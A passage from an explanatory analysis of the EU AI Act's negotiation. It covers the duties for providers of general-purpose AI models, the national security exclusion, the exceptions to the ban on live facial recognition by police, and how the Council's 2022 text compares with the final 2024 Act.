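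Belgium's main concern was that companies building on general-purpose systems would not get enough information. In the Council of the EU's *BE comments on 2nd part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022), it backed two Danish proposals. One would make the Commission specify within 18 months what providers had to share. The other would let companies rely on information about the system in the EU database where trade secrets prevented disclosure. The presidency accepted another part of the Danish package, on sandboxes and codes of conduct, but not these two proposals, which would have been more useful to the software firm with the recruitment tool.

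### From systems to models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 12 days after the ambassadors settled the text and six days before ministers adopted it. A chatbot that answers questions on almost any subject fits the Council's definition, but its provider would have had few specific duties until the Commission adopted its implementing act. This delay was harder to defend once millions of people were using such a system.

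In its June 2023 position, Parliament instead placed duties directly on providers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, test their models and provide documentation to companies that built on them. These duties would apply whether or not anyone used the model for a high-risk purpose. Providers of models that generate text, images or other content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

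Industry continued to object during the trilogue. In September 2023, about 15 associations urged the negotiators to focus on high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of detailed legal duties. This was a marked change for France, which had written the direct duties of May 2022. A December negotiating draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted openly published models from most of the rules.

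The final Act replaced Title IA with a chapter on general-purpose AI models. It defines them by what they can do, namely perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, which removes Germany's difficulty with the provider's intention. Providers of these models must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
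- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

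The developer in the recruitment example can no longer avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses, and small developers have no general exemption. The software firm must still make the tool itself meet the high-risk requirements.

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

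National authorities supervise most products built on these models. When one company makes both the model and the product, the 2024 Act gave the AI Office powers over the product as well. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) shows that the division of this work was still unsettled in April 2026, during talks on amending the Act.

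## How far were security agencies and police exempted?

The Czech text excluded military, defence and national security activities from the AI Act, so even the Act's bans would not bind an intelligence service protecting national security. Police, migration and border authorities stayed under the Act, but the Council exempted them from several duties that applied to other users of high-risk AI. Police would still have to respect the bans and most of the high-risk rules.

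### Four wordings for national security

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. By June 2022 the Council's draft had added national security. In the options paper it prepared that month, the Council of the EU noted that a "vast majority" of governments strongly supported an explicit exclusion, although some wanted the concept clarified. The presidency offered four versions of Article 2(3), which differed in two respects:

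| Option | What had to serve a military or security purpose | Exclusively? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (existing draft) | Developing or using the system | Yes |
| 1 | Developing or using the system | No |
| 2 | Placing it on the market or putting it into service | Yes |
| 3 | Placing it on the market or putting it into service | No |

The word "exclusively" mattered for products with more than one purpose. It meant that a company selling the same software to an army and an airport could not claim the exclusion for it, whereas one military customer might otherwise have been enough to exempt the product from the Act. The presidency warned that deleting the word could make it unclear which systems were excluded.

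Options 2 and 3 replaced "developed" with "placed on the market", so the exemption depended on a system's sale rather than its origin. Read literally, Option 0 exempted software developed exclusively for a security agency even if its maker later sold it to employers. Under Options 2 and 3, that later sale would bring it under the Act. The presidency thought security agencies would lose nothing from the change, because the Act did not cover the development phase anyway. But neither option mentioned use, so an intelligence service that bought an ordinary commercial product might have had to follow the Act.

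The presidency had not settled the first point by July, when a recital in its draft still had the word "exclusively" in square brackets. In October it moved the use of AI systems from a separate paragraph into Article 2(3), according to the Council of the EU.

The article that ministers adopted excludes AI systems from the Act "if and insofar" as somebody sells, supplies or uses them for military, defence or national security purposes, with or without modification. The exclusion applies whatever the type of entity, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. The article does not contain the word "exclusively", but "if and insofar" had much of the same effect, because it excludes an activity and leaves the product's other uses under the Act.

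### One tool, two customers

A company might develop software that searches recorded video for a particular face and sell it to a country's intelligence service and its police. The Council of the EU's recitals would bring this software under the Act because one of its purposes is law enforcement. The company would have to meet the high-risk requirements and the police would have to follow the duties for users, but the intelligence service could use the same software without following any of these rules.

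If the company sells only to the intelligence service, the Act does not apply. If the service later lends the software to the police, even temporarily, the police must make sure it complies with the Act. This could be difficult, since the company never had to test or document the software under the Act. If the company instead sells only to the police and the intelligence service borrows the software, the Act still does not cover the service's use.

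A police counter-terrorism unit is harder to classify. The text defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security, but it does not define national security. A unit investigating a planned bombing could describe the same video search as law enforcement or as national security. The government would first decide which it was, and a court could review that decision only if somebody found out and complained.

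### Did the treaty require so wide an exclusion?

Governments based the exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The recitals also cited the particular operational needs of security work and the national rules that govern it. For military AI, the recitals described public international law as the more appropriate framework, especially where lethal force is involved.

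AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, and other civil-society organisations object that a government could avoid the Act by invoking national security. The risk is greatest for banned practices. For example, a government that wanted to use live facial recognition at demonstrations could present the protesters as a security threat, and neither the ban nor its safeguards would then apply.

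The treaty supports an exclusion, but probably not one this broad. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national measure is not exempt from EU law merely because it protects national security. That case concerned telecoms companies that had to hand over data to security agencies. By analogy, the EU could arguably have regulated companies that sell AI to intelligence services and left the agencies' own operations to member states. The Council excluded both. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind the agencies, but do not require suppliers to test their software for accuracy or bias.

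### Live facial recognition in public places

Real-time remote biometric identification usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Commission proposed to ban police from using it in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The Council kept this structure. Its recitals warned that such systems could make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from demonstrating, and that police would have little time to correct mistakes. Under the adopted text, police could use live identification only when strictly necessary to:

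- search for specific potential victims of crime
- prevent a terrorist attack, or a specific and substantial threat to critical infrastructure or to people's lives, health or safety
- locate or identify someone in connection with an offence on the European arrest warrant list that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years, or another offence named in national law with a maximum of at least five.

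These exceptions are wider than the Commission's. Slovenia's draft of November 2021, published by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, had already dropped the requirement that a threat be imminent, added threats to critical infrastructure and health, and allowed others to operate the systems on behalf of the police. The Czech text kept these changes. The category of offences with a five-year maximum was not in the Commission's proposal either.

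A court or an independent administrative authority had to approve each police use of live facial recognition in public places. Police looking for a kidnapped child at a railway station, for example, could ask to compare passing faces with the child's photograph, within limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency they could start at once and request approval while the system was running, but they had to stop if the court or authority refused. Police could use the technology only if national law allowed it, and a country could choose not to allow it at all.

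The ban covered only law enforcement, so a shop that scanned its customers' faces would not have broken it, though the shop would have had to follow the high-risk rules and data protection law. In the Council of the EU's *HU comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022), Hungary proposed a general ban under which only police and those acting for them could use such systems, but the presidency did not accept this.

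Prisons, border control areas and online spaces did not count as publicly accessible. Germany asked whether the exception for border areas belonged in the articles, but the exception remained in a recital. Germany also reserved its position on biometric identification as a whole because its government was still discussing it, according to comments the Council of the EU circulated on 19 September.

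The ban did not cover searches of recorded footage either. In the Council of the EU's *IE comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022), Ireland argued that the boundary was unclear, because any computer system can return a result as soon as it receives an input and the draft did not define "capturing" biometric data. If extracting a face from an old photograph counted as capturing, the ban might apply to routine back-office checks. Ireland wanted these checks to continue, but the adopted text still did not define "capturing". Treaty protocols would in any case have released Ireland and Denmark from much of the ban.

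### Why "remote" disappeared and came back

For unclear reasons, earlier Council drafts had deleted the words "remote" and "at a distance" from the definition of remote biometric identification. The deletion widened the definition considerably, so that a police officer who compared a suspect's fingerprints with a database might have counted as using a biometric identification system.

The Netherlands objected to the definition in the Council of the EU's *NL comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022). It thought the definition was meant for facial recognition and said fingerprint identification was 99.9 per cent accurate in practice. Ireland was more concerned about a related rule requiring two people to verify each match separately. It thought this could be a significant burden for fingerprint and DNA matching, which staff could not easily repeat by hand.

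In October the presidency restored both phrases, saying it wanted to remove doubts about systems such as fingerprint identification. It also specified that remote identification happens without a person's active involvement. This clearly excludes a fingerprint scan at a police station. The exclusion is less clear for a print from a crime scene, because its owner takes no active part in the comparison, but the presidency's explanation suggests that such prints were meant to be excluded too.

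### Lighter duties for police and border authorities

Police AI listed in Annex III still had to meet the high-risk requirements. The Council's concessions concerned particular duties:

- **Registration:** providers did not have to enter police, migration, asylum and border systems in the EU database, and the authorities did not have to register their use of high-risk AI. Most other public bodies did.
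- **Two-person check:** police, migration, border and asylum authorities could act on a match that only one person had verified if EU or national law considered the double check disproportionate.
- **Confidentiality:** several duties to report or share information did not extend to "sensitive operational data".
- **Urgent use:** police and civil protection authorities could start using a system that had not completed its conformity assessment and ask for permission during or after use. If the authority refused, they had to stop and discard the results.
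- **Informing people:** police did not have to tell people that they were using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, where the law permitted this for tackling crime and provided safeguards.

A national parliament could waive the two-person check for its own police. This concession is hard to justify, because a wrong match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and the recitals already kept the burden small by suggesting that a system could log the two verifications automatically.

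The exemption from registration would have prevented journalists and defence lawyers from using the database to find out which systems a police force had bought. The presidency added this exemption for providers in October, together with a similar one for critical infrastructure. Finland had entered a reservation about listing critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, citing the lack of an adequate impact assessment and the close link with national security (Council of the EU, *FI comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal*, 2022).

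The September draft introduced confidentiality provisions that affected six articles. For example, users normally had to tell the provider if they had reason to think a system posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but police could now withhold sensitive operational data when they did so. Statewatch's *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology* asked what counted as such data and whether the exemption covered the algorithms. This was a fair criticism, because police have good reason to protect informants' names but much less reason to hide a system's error rate, and the adopted text did not define "sensitive operational data".

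The Council also removed three uses from Annex III: police detection of deepfakes, checks on whether travel documents are genuine, and crime analytics, which searches large datasets for hidden patterns. Slovenia had already removed crime analytics in 2021. Software that looked for links between burglaries would therefore no longer have been high-risk, but software that profiled individual suspects still would. Lie detectors, assessments of the reliability of evidence and predictions of reoffending also stayed on the list. So did tools for assessing the risk a traveller poses or examining asylum and visa applications.

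AI in the EU's large border and police databases, such as the Schengen Information System, received a separate exemption. The Act would not apply to AI components introduced up to a year after its general start date, unless new legislation significantly changed their design or purpose.

Hungary and the Netherlands asked for emotion recognition to be classified as high-risk in every setting, and the Netherlands wanted the same for biometric categorisation. The adopted high-risk list included emotion recognition only when police, migration or border authorities used it.

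### Objections from Washington and Berlin

The Council's text exempted foreign authorities that worked with EU police or courts under international agreements. The U.S. Government considered this too narrow, arguing that it left out border management, that much police cooperation takes place without a formal agreement, and that new agreements would take years to conclude. It said American agencies would "likely stop sharing" information if they risked having to disclose their methods to EU regulators.

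The US government had an obvious interest in a wider exemption, but its point about informal cooperation was practical. It also wanted the exception for threats to cover "credible" threats instead of "specific" ones, so that police could protect major public events. The Council accepted neither proposal. Replacing "specific" would have weakened the ban considerably, since a large event can face a credible general threat for days without any particular plot.

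Germany's governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to seek an EU ban on biometric recognition in public spaces. The digital-rights group Digitalcourage accused the government of breaking that promise, according to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence*. Germany supported the general approach in the December vote but later moved closer to Parliament's negotiators on biometric recognition and predictive policing, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act, biometrics use*.

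### What the final Act kept

In June 2023 Parliament voted for a text that banned live identification in public places without exceptions and had no exclusion for national security. Police use of remote biometric identification became a major obstacle in the trilogue, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. In the deal reached in December 2023, the Council kept its national security exclusion and its exceptions to the ban on live identification, and Parliament obtained tighter conditions and some new bans.

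| Issue | Council, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Excluded "if and insofar" as the purpose is security | Excluded, but the purpose must be exclusively security |
| Offences that justify live identification | Arrest warrant list (at least three years), or others named in national law (at least five) | A list of 16 types of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
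| Urgent live identification | Request approval without undue delay during use | Request approval within 24 hours; delete the data if refused |
| Searching recorded footage for a suspect | No special approval | Approval needed, at the latest within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect |
| Registration of police and border systems | None | In a section of the database closed to the public |
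| Two-person check | Police and border authorities may be exempt | Unchanged |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk only for police, migration and border authorities | High-risk generally; banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |

Restoring the word "exclusively" does not change the result for the company with two customers. Its software is still covered because the company also sells it to the police, and the intelligence service may still use it freely.

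Parliament also secured a ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police must normally assess how live identification affects fundamental rights and register the system before using it. The final Act kept the exemption for sensitive operational data but defined the term as data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, which partly answers Statewatch's question. It did not restore the three uses that the Council had removed from Annex III. The exemption for foreign authorities now covers "cooperation" as well as agreements, as the US government had wanted, but only if the other country adequately protects fundamental rights.

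The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on them that month, but a country still needs its own law before its police may use live identification. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition. Attending a banned march is a minor offence and fits none of the Act's exceptions, so whether the Hungarian rules violate the Act's ban on live identification depends largely on whether police compare the images quickly enough for this to count as "real-time". Ireland had raised the uncertainty about what counts as "real-time" in 2022.

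The postponement of the Annex III duties to December 2027 includes those for biometrics and law enforcement, as Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) noted when the Council and Parliament had both proposed it. The requirement that police get approval to search recorded footage is also postponed, so until that date only national law and data protection rules limit such searches.
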